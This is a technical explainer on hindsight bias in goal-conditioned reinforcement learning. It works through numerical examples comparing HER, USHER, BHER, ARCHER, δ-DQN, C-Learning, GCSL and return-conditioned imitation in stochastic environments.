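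A larger $\alpha$ wastes more of the data on goals that the agent rarely reaches. At $\alpha=1$, all weights are 1 and there is no bias, but no goals are relabeled in hindsight, so the agent must learn from the sparse rewards that HER was meant to overcome.

Schramm and colleagues give $\alpha$ for the Q-function as 0.01 in the main text and 0.1 in the appendix, so it is unclear which compromise they made. The largest possible weight is 100 with the first value and 10 with the second, and anyone reproducing the results would have to try both.

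### Errors in the density

The weights are accurate only if the estimated densities are. If the network estimates $f(\text{G}\mid\text{trap})$ as 0.1 when the true value is 0.2, the simple weight of a failure is 6 instead of 3, and the estimated success rate falls to 0.33. With $\alpha=0.1$, the same error gives a weight of 4 and an estimated success rate of 0.38. The uniformly drawn goals therefore reduce the effect of density errors as well as limiting the largest weight.

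Schramm and colleagues therefore describe the algorithm as "asymptotically unbiased", meaning that its bias disappears as the amount of data grows without limit. With limited data, USHER still has some error, but unlike the error it replaces, this one can be fixed with more experience, provided the network can represent the density.

In deterministic environments, the two densities are equal, so $W$ is 1 whatever the value of $\alpha$, and USHER should behave like HER with some uniformly drawn goals added. But if the network estimates the two densities slightly differently, the weights will differ from 1 and add noise, even though HER has no bias to correct in these environments.

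Hidden conditions can also make the weights wrong, because they break the Markov step in the derivation. Suppose a boat at a junction cannot sense the wind. From there, it reaches its goal 90% of the time in calm weather and 10% of the time in a gale. Boats from the north always arrive in calm weather, and boats from the south always arrive in a gale. If equal numbers come from each side, the density network learns a 50% chance of reaching the goal from the junction. The correct figure for a boat from the north is 90%, so with $\alpha=0$ its weight is 1.8 times too high. Adding the direction of arrival to the state would solve the problem here.

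### Clipping the weights

Large weights are the main source of noise, so Schramm and colleagues also clip them, moving any weight outside a range to the nearest end of that range. A constant $c$ sets the range's width. Clipping makes the estimate less noisy but brings back part of the bias, because the largest weights belong to the failures that relabeling made rarest.

Suppose the weights have to stay between 0.7 and 1.3, with $\alpha=0.01$ and every attempt aimed at G. The weight of a success rises from 0.60 to 0.7, and the weight of a failure falls from 2.9 to 1.3. The estimated success rate is then 0.72, about a third of the way from the uncorrected 0.83 to the true 0.5. The learner still chooses correctly, because the safe route is worth 0.81. If the safe route were worth only 0.6, the learner would wrongly take the risky step.

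Limiting the weights to a narrow range removes a smaller share of the error when the agent practices many goals, which is also when the error is largest. With one attempt in ten aimed at G, the uncorrected estimate is about 0.98, and weights between 0.7 and 1.3 lower it only to 0.95. Relabeling multiplies the apparent odds of success by 41, while weights in this range can reduce them by a factor of at most 1.3/0.7, or about 1.9.

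The main text reports that USHER performed best with $c$ near 0.3, which suggests a narrow range for the weights. If so, the version that worked best was not the one the proof covers, and the noise of the exact weights did more harm than the remaining bias. The appendix, however, lists $c$ as 100. A range that wide would leave almost every weight unchanged, and since $\alpha=0.1$ already limits the weights to 10, it would probably have no effect. The two sets of values describe quite different algorithms, one with a mild correction and the other with a nearly full one.

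### Identical goals and the neural network

The earlier result that two-goal HER is already correct for identical goals in continuous spaces seems to make the weights unnecessary, since the two goals are always the same when the agent acts. The Bellman equation shows why errors for other pairs cannot spread to these ones. Setting both goals to $g$ gives

$$Q(s,a,g,g)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,r(s',g)+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s',g),g,g)\,\big].$$

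The value on the left depends only on other values with two identical goals.

But a learner that used only this fact would gain nothing from relabeling, because the relabeled samples would never affect the values it acts on. To be useful, the samples must change those values through the network's generalization, which also lets in the bias.

Suppose the goal G in the risky-step example is a spot on a table, and a successful attempt lands within a few millimeters of it. The 100 original samples have identical goals, and 50 of them are successes. The 200 relabeled samples from successful attempts have reward goals a few millimeters from G, and all of them are successes. Without weights, the function that fits these data perfectly is 0.5 when the two goals are identical and 1 when they differ by a millimeter. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions and will not easily reproduce a dip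 at a single point. A network that cannot distinguish the two cases averages over all 300 samples and outputs 0.83, the same value as ordinary HER.

With accurate weights, the estimate for the neighboring spots is also 0.5. The function then has no dip, and the network can generalize from the relabeled samples without learning their bias. Using two goals makes the correct answer available in principle, and the weights let a network realistically learn it.

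### Tests in simulation and on a robot

Schramm and colleagues tested USHER in the three environments described earlier in which HER goes wrong: the grid world with the risky shortcut, the continuous space with the freeze action, and the noisy simulated car. They also tested it on a driving task with a red light and on the simulated arm from the original HER experiments, where the aim was only to avoid losing performance. They conclude that USHER is effective in stochastic robot tasks and does not sacrifice performance in deterministic ones. Where they state the number of training runs, it is five.

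The most informative results come from two other robots. One throws an object, and it succeeded in 75% of attempts with USHER and 55% with HER. Hindsight bias should matter in throwing because the robot cannot correct for bad luck after it releases the object, much as it cannot recover from falling into the trap.

In simulation, a wheeled robot reached its goal nearly every time with USHER and about half the time with HER. On the physical robot, USHER succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and HER in 4 of 10. That difference could easily be due to chance. If both policies were equally good and 10 of the 20 trials succeeded overall, USHER would have at least 6 of those successes about a third of the time. Confirming a true difference between 60% and 40% would take nearly 100 trials per method.

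Ten trials each would probably have been enough to reveal a gap as large as the one in simulation. A result of 10 to 5, for example, would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The hardware results therefore suggest that much of the advantage did not carry over from the simulator to the real robot, possibly because real wheels slip and real sensors err differently from simulated ones. Values that were correct for the simulator's noise would then no longer be correct.

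USHER requires about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as HER. On a physical robot, this adds relatively little to the total training time, because collecting trajectories usually takes far longer than computing updates. In a fast simulator, HER could use the same computing time for more updates, so a comparison at an equal number of updates favors USHER. However, more updates would not remove HER's bias. In an environment like the one with the freeze action, they would only bring HER's estimates closer to the wrong values.

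All of these results come from the researchers who developed the method. Later work on goal-conditioned learning, such as *GCHR*, cites USHER as a correction for HER's bias, but these citations don't independently confirm the results. The conflicting values of $\alpha$ and $c$ make an independent test more valuable than usual.

### The dispute over an earlier correction

Before USHER, Bai, Wang and colleagues proposed another way to correct HER with weights, called bias-corrected HER (BHER), in *Addressing Hindsight Bias in Multigoal Reinforcement Learning*. The journal issue is dated 2023, but Bai lists the paper under 2021 in *Publications*. Bai and colleagues argue, much as Schramm and colleagues do, that HER wrongly assumes that swapping the goal does not change the likelihood of the sampled transitions and trajectories.

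Schramm and colleagues object that BHER's weights still treat the transition from one state to the next as independent of the relabeled goal, an assumption that fails when the goal comes from the outcome.

The objection is easiest to follow with the likelihood of a whole trajectory. If an agent pursues a goal $g$ that was fixed in advance, the likelihood of its actions and the resulting states is

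$$\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t,g)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

To replace the original goal $g_o$ with the hindsight goal $g_h$, one can divide the likelihood under $g_h$ by the likelihood under $g_o$. The factors $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ appear in both and cancel, which leaves

$$\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t,g_h)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t,g_o)}.$$

This ratio measures whether the policy would have chosen the same actions for the new goal. It contains no information about whether the actions had a lucky outcome.

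*Consistent Experience Replay in High-Dimensional Continuous Control with Decayed Hindsights* (2022) describes a related method that uses this ratio explicitly. It derives the same product of action probabilities from the premise that the environment's dynamics are independent of goals. In the risky-step example, every attempt was aimed at G, so all samples with goal G, whether successes or failures, also had G as their original goal. Their ratios are therefore all 1, and the estimate stays at 0.83.

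If the attempts had many different original goals, the ratio would no longer be 1 for every relabeled success. An attempt that aimed at another goal but reached G would get more weight if the policy was more likely to take the risky step for G than for the other goal, and less weight if it was less likely. The estimate could rise or fall, but the size of the change would not depend on how often the risky step fails, so the estimate could be correct only by coincidence. In practice, the method keeps the ratio below 1 and uses it to reduce the rewards of relabeled samples. This can lower an inflated value, but the size of the reduction doesn't depend on the true failure rate either.

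Whether all of this applies to BHER depends on its exact weights. *Consistent Experience Replay in High-Dimensional Continuous Control with Decayed Hindsights* describes them as accounting for the likelihood of regenerating the sampled trajectories, which is consistent with the objection. It says BHER also shifts the correction from samples with zero reward to samples with nonzero reward, and leaves the effect of this shift to future work. If the weights are ratios of action probabilities, they cannot remove hindsight bias in a stochastic environment, as Schramm and colleagues argue, even though Bai and colleagues identified the changed transitions as part of the problem.

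Good results in robot simulations do not show whether importance weights remove the error. In 2022, Bai and colleagues compared BHER with HER and other variants on difficult tasks with a simulated arm and a simulated hand, using six random seeds. They report that BHER outperformed several leading methods and did particularly well at turning a block and a pen in the hand. These tasks belong to the standard collections in which Park and colleagues found no stochastic dynamics, and Blier and Ollivier proved that HER has no hindsight bias to correct in a deterministic environment.

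An improvement there must have another cause, possibly the mismatch in behavior that the ratio does measure. A relabeled trajectory may contain actions that the current policy would never choose for the new goal. Giving such samples less weight does not change the correct Q-values, but it can change which samples a network of limited size fits most closely. BHER may therefore improve the choice of training data without correcting for luck. A comparison in the environment with the freeze action would separate the two effects, because an algorithm that weights samples only by the policy's choices should still overvalue freezing.

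## What other corrections have been tried?

A correction for luck has to put the failures that relabeling moved to other goals back into the estimate. Some proposed methods do this without computing USHER's weights, while others correct a different error.

### Larger rewards for relabeled samples

Lanka and Wu attribute the bias to a mismatch between the recorded actions and those the policy would choose for the new goal. Their method, ARCHER, reduces the mismatch by giving relabeled samples higher rewards than original ones. This raises the Q-values of the recorded actions, so the policy becomes more likely to choose them for the new goal.

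The method multiplies original rewards by $\lambda_r$ and relabeled rewards by $\lambda_h$. $\lambda_h$ must be larger than $\lambda_r$ if success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, but smaller if every unsuccessful step earns $-1$, so that a relabeled unsuccessful step earns, for example, $-0.5$.

Lanka and Wu tested multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 2 on two simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to put its tip on a target. In Finger, a similar arm flicks a spinner so that the spinner's tip stops at a target. They averaged the learning curves over five random seeds. ARCHER learned faster than HER in both tasks, and reversing the multipliers made learning slower than HER. When they switched from penalties to positive rewards, the better ordering reversed too, as they had predicted. In some experiments HER caught up later, so the benefit was more in speed than in final success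 rate.

These results do not show that ARCHER corrects for luck, because HER had no hindsight bias of the kind derived above. Only the starting positions and targets were random, and the physics simulator determined everything after that.

In the risky-step example, with $\lambda_r=1$ and $\lambda_h=2$, arriving at G earns 1 in each of the 50 original successes and 2 in each of the 200 relabeled ones. Including the 50 failures, the average value of the risky step is 450/300, or 1.5. The last step of the safe route also has four relabeled samples for each original one, so the safe route's value rises from 0.81 to 1.46. Both values grow by a factor of 1.8, so the learner still takes the risky step.

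The result is different with penalties. Suppose each step incurs a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches G, and a trapped agent is penalized forever, so a fall brings a total penalty of 10. The true penalties are 5 for the risky step and 1.9 for the safe route. HER estimates the risky step's penalty at 1.67 and chooses that step. With $\lambda_r=1$ and $\lambda_h=0.5$, this estimate stays at 1.67 because all the failures with goal G are original samples. The estimate for the safe route falls to 1.31 because more than half of its samples with goal G have their penalties halved, so the learner correctly chooses the safe route.

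This is a different kind of luck, because the risky step still appears to cost a third of what it does. If the safe route took four steps instead of three, its estimated cost would be 1.93 and the learner would go back to choosing the risky step, even though the true cost would be 2.7 for the safe route and 5 for the risky step.

Schramm and colleagues instead describe ARCHER as giving relabeled samples more weight in the loss, which would increase the bias. Counting each relabeled sample twice, for example, would raise the apparent success rate of the risky step from 0.83 to 0.90.

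### Multi-step targets

Multi-step HER also deals with actions that the agent chose for another goal. The Bellman target used so far takes one reward from the data and estimates the rest, so news of a success moves back through a trajectory one step per update. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, relabeled $n$ consecutive steps with the same goal and added up their rewards before using an estimate:

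$$r'_t+\gamma r'_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r'_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n\,Q(s_{t+n},a^{\pi},g').$$

Here $g'$ is the relabeled goal, each $r'$ is a reward recomputed for it, and $a^{\pi}$ is the action the current policy would take for $g'$ in the last state. Using several rewards at once speeds up learning but introduces an error. Suppose a robot was carrying a mug to a cabinet, and the relabeled goal is a spot on the table that it passed over on a detour. The multi-step target charges the table goal for the whole detour, although a robot that wanted the table would have gone straight there. For deterministic policies, the shortfall is

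$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\gamma^i\big[Q(s_{t+i},\pi(s_{t+i}))-Q(s_{t+i},a_{t+i})\big],$$

where the goal is left out for brevity. Each term compares the action the current policy would choose with the one in the data. The sum is zero if $n=1$ or if the two actions always agree.

Unlike hindsight bias, this off-policy error occurs in deterministic environments, and it usually makes the target too low, because the current policy tends to be better than the recorded actions. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the plain multi-step method got worse as $n$ increased, especially with a simulated hand that had to move its fingertips to given positions.

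One proposed remedy averages the targets for different numbers of steps, with less weight on the longer ones. With the tested setting of three steps and $\lambda=0.7$, the one-step target gets 46% of the weight and the three-step target 22%. The other remedy keeps only the first step from the data and simulates the rest with a learned model of the environment, using the actions the current policy would take. Both learned faster than HER across eight simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each.

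Neither remedy is designed to correct for luck, as Schramm and colleagues also point out. In the version of the example with two risky steps in a row, the one-step method estimated a 56% chance of reaching G when the true chance was 25%. A two-step target gives 50%, because 75 of the 150 samples with goal G come from attempts that reached it. The learned model also has trouble in stochastic environments because it predicts a single next state and minimizes the squared error. For a step that ends either at G or in the trap, it would predict a point somewhere between them.

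*Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023) further divides the off-policy error into a "shooting" bias, which builds up on the way to the goal, and a "shifting" bias, which builds up after the agent reaches it. Shifting bias exists because an agent that reaches a goal may not stay there. Both biases concern the choice of actions, so removing them would not correct the overestimate of the risky step.

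### Hindsight policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, raising those that preceded high rewards. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight policy gradients*, extended them to goals other than the one the agent was pursuing. If trajectory $i$ had the original goal $g_i$, their basic estimate of the gradient from $N$ trajectories is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_g p(g)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,g)\sum_{t'>t}\Bigg[\prod_{k<t'}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k,g)}{\pi(a_k\mid s_k,g_i)}\Bigg]r(s_{t'},g).$$

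The states, actions and weights on the right all belong to trajectory $i$. The product in brackets is the ratio of action probabilities from the dispute over BHER. The objection there was that the ratio has no term for luck.

Here the ratio is enough because the formula sums over every possible goal, weighted by how often users or designers ask for it, and not only the goals that the trajectory reached. A trajectory that missed G therefore still counts toward the estimate for G, with a reward of zero.

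Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts at another goal, H. Its policy takes the risky step 20% of the time when pursuing H and 80% when pursuing G. Of the 100 attempts, 20 take the risky step, and 10 of those reach G. Each of these 10 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so together they count as 40 successes in 100 attempts. This is correct, since an agent pursuing G would take the risky step 80% of the time and succeed in half of those cases. HER would go wrong here because it leaves the attempts that missed G out of the average.

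Blier and Ollivier nevertheless write, without a derivation, that hindsight policy gradients have a bias similar to HER's. This is wrong for the formula above, which Rauber and colleagues prove is unbiased in Theorem 5.1, even when transitions are random. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also calls these estimators unbiased, but objects that the terms with a nonzero reward remain rare.

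But Rauber and colleagues found that the unbiased formula made learning unstable, probably because the products of ratios are so noisy, and their reported experiments use modified versions. They divided each ratio by the sum of the ratios across trajectories, which makes the estimate less noisy while still letting it converge to the correct value as the amount of data grows. In some experiments they also used only a few randomly chosen goals from those each trajectory reached, and the estimate is then generally not guaranteed to converge to the correct value.

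A further modification can bring hindsight bias back. Policy gradient methods often subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the agent can expect from its current state, so that an action becomes more likely only if it does better than expected. Suppose the baseline for G is 0.81, the value of the safe route, and the agent takes the risky step in 100 attempts aimed at G. The 50 successes each contribute 0.19 and the 50 failures each contribute −0.81, for a total of −31, so the risky step should become less likely. To save computation, Rauber and colleagues applied the baseline only to goals that the trajectory reached. The failures then contribute nothing, the total is +9.5, and the risky step becomes more likely. Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that this version is inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to the right answer as data increases. Blier and Ollivier's remark would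 be fair if it referred to this version.

The form of the reward matters for a similar reason. The agent in these experiments received a reward only on reaching its goal, so goals that a trajectory missed could be left out of the sum. With a penalty of 1 for every unsuccessful step, nearly every goal would have a nonzero term and would have to be included.

In the experiments, hindsight helped most where success was rarest. On the 16-bit bit-flipping problem, the ordinary policy gradient did no better than chance, while the hindsight version learned quickly and stayed stable. The hindsight version with a baseline also learned, but its policies later got worse. Rauber and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to a poorly fitted baseline, although leaving out the missed goals could have contributed.

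Two of their environments could in principle reveal bias caused by luck. In one, a grid of four rooms, a random action replaced the agent's choice 20% of the time. The hindsight methods learned faster, but no method learned a satisfactory policy. A wrong step in a grid is also easy to undo, so even HER might suffer little bias there.

The video game Ms. Pac-Man is a better test, because an attempt ends if an enemy catches the agent. With 16 trajectories per update, the hindsight version was ahead early in training, but the ordinary policy gradient ended up with better policies. The hindsight version was using only three reached goals per trajectory, out of as many as 28. With two trajectories per update and all reached goals included, it outperformed the ordinary policy gradient. This supports the researchers' explanation that the hindsight version had fallen behind because it used so few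 goals, and suggests that the ratios can work in an environment of this kind.

Later work has focused on making the method more stable. *Hindsight Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) limits how far each update can change the policy and measures that change with less noise. It reports consistently better results than hindsight policy gradients on Atari games and simulated robots.

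### Computing the sparse reward exactly

Blier and Ollivier dropped relabeling altogether. Relabeling exists because an agent almost never reaches a goal that was fixed in advance. But in a multi-goal problem the designer knows exactly where the reward for each goal is, so there is no need to wait for the agent to reach it.

Their derivation starts with a reward of 1 within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the goal, divided by the volume of that region. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the reward becomes rarer but larger, and its average effect on the update approaches a finite limit. In the limit, the reward is a Dirac distribution, an infinitely narrow spike at the goal. Averaging over this spike amounts to evaluating the rest of the expression at the goal, so the algorithm can compute the reward term without ever observing a success.

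The resulting algorithm is called δ-DQN. It takes a stored step from $s$ to $s'$, draws a goal $g$ independently of the trajectory, and changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\partial_\theta q_\theta(s,a,\varphi(s))+\partial_\theta q_\theta(s,a,g)\Big(\gamma\max_{a'}q_{\text{tar}}(s',a',g)-q_\theta(s,a,g)\Big).$$

Here $\varphi(s)$ is the goal that the state $s$ satisfies, and $q_{\text{tar}}$ is a copy of the network, used to compute the targets. The first term is the reward, which raises the value of $s$ for the goal the agent is already at. The second term is an ordinary Bellman update with no reward, which passes values from $s'$ back to $s$ and otherwise shrinks them.

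Luck cannot distort either term, because the action cannot influence the earlier state that determines the goal $\varphi(s)$, and $g$ is drawn independently. The function $q$ is a density, so it measures how often the agent reaches a goal relative to how often that goal is drawn. With ten equally likely goals, $q$ is ten times the usual Q-value. This scaling is the same for every action, so it does not change which action ranks highest.

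In the risky-step example, suppose there are ten possible goals, each state has its own table entry, and the agent's last step is a stop at G. With a learning rate $\eta$, each sample of that stop adds $\eta$ to $q$, the value of being at G. In one draw out of ten, $g$ is also G, and the second term subtracts $\eta q$. The two effects balance on average at $q=10$, which corresponds to the correct Q-value of 1.

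For the risky step, the learner updates the value for G whenever it draws G, whether the stored step ended at G or in the trap. Half of the targets are therefore $0.9\times10=9$ and half are 0, and the average is 4.5. The safe route comes to 7.3, so the learner chooses correctly. (The corresponding Q-values are 0.45 and 0.73 instead of 0.5 and 0.81 because this formulation pays the reward one step later.)

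Blier and Ollivier tested δ-DQN in the continuous space with wraparound edges. It learned with four coordinates, with the freeze action that made HER fail, and with six coordinates, where ordinary Q-learning failed. But HER learned fastest in every environment where it could learn. All the methods worked on a simulated arm that only had to reach a point. When the arm had to push an object, δ-DQN failed and HER succeeded.

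Blier and Ollivier give two reasons for these failures. The network has to accurately represent values that are enormous near the goal and tiny elsewhere. The update is also noisy, because the exact reward term only gives the value of already being at a goal. The second term carries that value back to earlier states only when the sampled goal is one those states lead to, which rarely happens in a large space. Choosing goals closer to the trajectory would help, but they saw no obvious way to do that without bringing back HER's bias.

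Schramm and colleagues used the same kind of update to estimate densities and found that it could diverge. The first term always pushes the value up at the exact goals the agent achieved. The second term usually pushes values down, but at goals drawn separately, which in a continuous space practically never match the achieved ones. In their experiments, the values at achieved goals kept growing until a drawn goal landed close by, then crashed to zero and began to grow again.

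With a finite set of trajectories and goals, the network may have no stable solution. USHER avoids this by drawing some goals from the trajectory's own future, so the upward and downward pushes can fall on the same goal. Schramm and colleagues also tested a version of the δ method for continuous actions. It was unbiased but struggled with noise in the four-dimensional space with the freeze action, and USHER clearly outperformed the δ method on the reaching task.

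Blier and Ollivier also derived an actor-critic version, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The value network takes separate policy and reward goals as inputs, as USHER later did. A variant of this algorithm succeeded and failed in the same environments as δ-DQN, so the difficulties do not seem specific to Q-learning.

### Learning how often an action leads to a goal

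Another way to avoid spikes in the reward is to turn the problem into classification, as Eysenbach and colleagues did in *C-Learning* and *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. A classifier takes a state, an action and a candidate goal, and predicts whether the candidate comes from later in the same trajectory or is a random state from the whole dataset.

The positive examples look just like HER's relabeled samples. But while HER estimates how often the risky step succeeded among samples with goal G, the classifier estimates how often G followed the risky step. That estimate includes falls into the trap, which count as cases where something other than G followed.

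Suppose a quarter of all the stored states are at G. Pairing each of 100 risky steps with a later state from the same attempt gives 50 pairs with G and 50 with the trap. Pairing the same steps with random states gives about 25 more pairs with G. The odds that a pair with G is genuine are therefore 50 to 25, or 2. In general, an ideal classifier that sees equal numbers of both kinds of pairs learns the odds

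$$\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

Multiplying the odds of 2 by the 25% share of G gives 0.5, the true success rate. The learner can skip this multiplication when ranking actions for a fixed goal, because $p(g)$ is the same for every action.

In its simplest form, the method still has the off-policy error, because the later states depend on what the agent was trying to do when it collected the data. Suppose half of the agents that took the first step of the safe route had other goals and turned off before G. The classifier would learn that the safe route leads to G half the time, although an agent trying to reach G would always get there. After discounting, the safe route would be worth about 0.41 and the risky step 0.5, so the learner would take the risky step even though its estimate for that step is correct.

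*C-Learning* addresses this with a version that looks only one step ahead in the data and uses the next state as a positive example. For a randomly drawn goal, it uses the classifier's own estimate at the next state, assuming the action the current policy would take for that goal. As in δ-DQN, the random goal is independent of the outcome, so the update corrects for the agent's old goals without making lucky actions look reliable.

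## Does the error persist when an agent only imitates relabeled trajectories?

Many systems that use relabeled data, such as those of Li et al. and Sumers et al., only imitate the relabeled trajectories and never learn a Q-value. They therefore have no estimate of success for relabeling to inflate, but luck still affects which actions they copy.

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, turned this kind of imitation into a complete learning algorithm, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). The agent draws a goal, runs its current policy and records the trajectory. It then discards the original goal and makes a training example from every pair of an earlier and a later state. If the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ and was in state $g$ after $h$ steps, the example teaches the policy to take $a$ in $s$ when the goal is $g$ and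 $h$ steps remain. The agent trains its policy on these examples by supervised learning, then collects new trajectories and repeats the cycle.

### What the imitator learns

With unlimited data and a network that fits it exactly, the imitator takes each action as often as that action occurs among the examples with the same state and goal. Bayes' rule gives this frequency:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s,g)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\;P(g\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{old}}(a'\mid s)\;P(g\mid s,a')}.$$

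Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$ is how often the old policy took action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over all the goals it was pursuing, and $P(g\mid s,a)$ is the chance that its trajectory then reached $g$. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) derives the formula for GCSL and for upside-down reinforcement learning, a closely related method.

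The chance of reaching $g$ in this formula is the true chance under the old policy, so relabeling has not inflated it. But the imitator still takes less reliable actions, only less often, instead of always choosing the action most likely to reach $g$. An action that works half the time keeps half the weight of one that always works, and the imitator drops an action entirely only if it never works.

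In the risky-step example, suppose that success is all that matters, so there is no discount for the longer route. The safe route is then worth 1 and the risky step 0.5. Suppose also that the old policy makes 100 attempts at G and starts half of them with the risky step. Of those 50, 25 reach G, as do all 50 attempts on the safe route. The risky step therefore accounts for 25 of the 75 successes, and the imitator takes it one third of the time. Its success rate is

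$$\tfrac13\times0.5+\tfrac23\times1=0.83,$$

up from 0.75 for the old policy, when 1 was possible. (HER's estimate for the risky step was also 0.83, but that is a coincidence. That number was an overestimate, and this one is a real success rate.) With the same criterion, HER would value the risky step at 0.83 and the safe route at 1, and would take the safe route every time. So the Q-learner, with its biased estimate, does better here than the imitator, which has no biased estimate at all.

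Ghosh and colleagues' objective is to be at the goal when time runs out. As they point out, this favors routes that are sure to arrive over shorter but riskier ones, but imitation doesn't maximize that objective in this example.

The size of the error depends on how often the old policy takes the risky step. If it does so in 90 of 100 attempts, 45 of the 55 successes contain that step. The imitator then takes it 82% of the time and succeeds in 59% of its attempts. Always picking the imitator's most likely action, instead of sampling from its probabilities, would solve the problem in the first case. In the second, it would make the problem worse because the agent would take the risky step every time.

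### Repeating the procedure

Each round of collecting and imitating halves the odds of the risky step, since the step works half as often as the safe route. The odds go from 1:1 to 1:2, 1:4 and 1:8, so the share of risky steps falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9, and the success rate climbs to 83%, 90% and 94%. With a single decision and a single goal, imitation never makes the agent worse. If $q$ is an action's chance of reaching the goal, the new success rate is

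$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]}=\mathbb{E}[q]+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\mathbb{E}[q]},$$

where the averages are over the old policy's actions. The first term is the old success rate, and the second cannot be negative.

This sequence assumes unlimited data and an exact fit. It also assumes that the agent stays at G once it arrives and has at least three steps, because with only one step the risky step would be the only way to get there. Finally, each round must train only on the newest trajectories, and every attempt must aim at G. GCSL as published keeps all the earlier trajectories, which slows the improvement. The table shows how often the imitator takes the risky step when one of the last two assumptions fails.

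| Round | Newest data only, every attempt aimed at G | All data kept, every attempt aimed at G | Newest data only, one attempt in ten aimed at G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 32% |
| 3 | 11% | 22% | 32% |

The last column assumes that the agent starts half of its other attempts with the risky step and each first action leads to G as often as before. The share then levels off near 32%. Relabeling pools all attempts that reached G, whatever goal the agent was pursuing, so nine tenths of the data come from behavior that never improves with respect to G.

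Štrupl and colleagues built a small environment in which the pooling does even more damage. The agent takes a single action to reach its goal, which is equally likely to be state 0 or state 1. The first action leads to state 0 with probability $\alpha$ and to state 1 otherwise, and the second does the reverse. With $\alpha=0.6$, the best policy succeeds 60% of the time.

Suppose training starts from that best policy. Averaged over the two goals, it takes each action half the time, and this average is all that the formula retains of it. For either goal, the imitator therefore takes the right action with probability

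$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.4}=0.6.$$

Its success rate is $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$. One round of imitation makes a perfect policy worse, and later rounds don't repair it, because the average over the two goals is still one half. In a simulation by Štrupl and colleagues with 10,000 trajectories per round, performance dropped sharply from the optimal starting point, and the learned action probabilities stayed more than 0.3 away from the optimal ones.

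This result is compatible with the guarantee that Ghosh and colleagues had proved for stochastic environments. Their Theorem 3.1 states that

$$J(\pi)\ge J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi)-4T(T-1)\,\delta^2+C,$$

where $J$ is the success rate, $J_{\text{GCSL}}$ measures how well the policy reproduces the relabeled actions, $T$ is the length of an attempt, $\delta$ is the largest difference between the new and old policies, and $C$ is a constant. Better imitation raises the right-hand side, but a higher lower bound doesn't stop the success rate itself from falling. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, likewise conclude that methods of this kind do not necessarily improve the policy. They propose a simple modification that does guarantee improvement, under some assumptions.

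In deterministic environments, however, an action that once led to the goal in $h$ steps will again put the agent in a state from which it can reach the goal in $h-1$ steps. In that state, the imitator again copies only actions that led to the goal in the remaining time, so it reaches the goal. Ghosh and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 guarantees the best possible success rate if the old policy gives every action a nonzero probability and the imitator fits the data exactly.

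### Asking for a high return

The same problem occurs in return-conditioned supervised learning, a popular family of methods that replace the goal with a trajectory's return, the sum of its rewards. These methods label every stored trajectory with the return it achieved and train a policy to reproduce the actions given that label. To get good behavior, the user then asks for a high return. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of neural network as language models.

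Since the label comes from the outcome, the imitation formula applies with the return in place of $g$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived it in this form and proved how far the result can fall short. They consider attempts of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. At each step, the reward and the next state may differ from their usual values with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If a fraction of at least $\alpha$ of the stored trajectories achieved the requested return, and the request drops by each reward as the agent receives it, then

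$$\text{requested return}-\text{average return achieved}\;\le\;\varepsilon\left(\frac1{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

With $\varepsilon=0$, the bound is zero and the agent achieves the requested return, but the guarantee weakens quickly as noise increases. With ten steps and one trajectory in ten achieving the requested return, the bound is 1.2 at 0.1% noise and 12 at 1% noise. A bound of 12 guarantees nothing, because the highest possible return is 10.

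The paper also gives examples where the loss does occur. In one, the first action always gives a reward of 0.99, and the second gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. If the user asks for a return of 1, the imitator always takes the second action, because no trajectory with the first action ever had a return of 1. Its average return is then 0.01. Asking for 0.99 would fix this, but the user has to know that 0.99 is the right number. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of the Decision Transformer generally set the initial request above the highest theoretically possible return, although a request that is much too high or too low hurts performance.

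In another example, no requested reward makes the imitator reliably choose the good action. The good action gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 99% and the bad one with a probability of 1%, but the old policy took the good action only 1% of the time. Good and bad actions are therefore equally common among the trajectories with a reward of 1, so an imitator asked for that reward picks between them at random. Its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.99 for always taking the good action.

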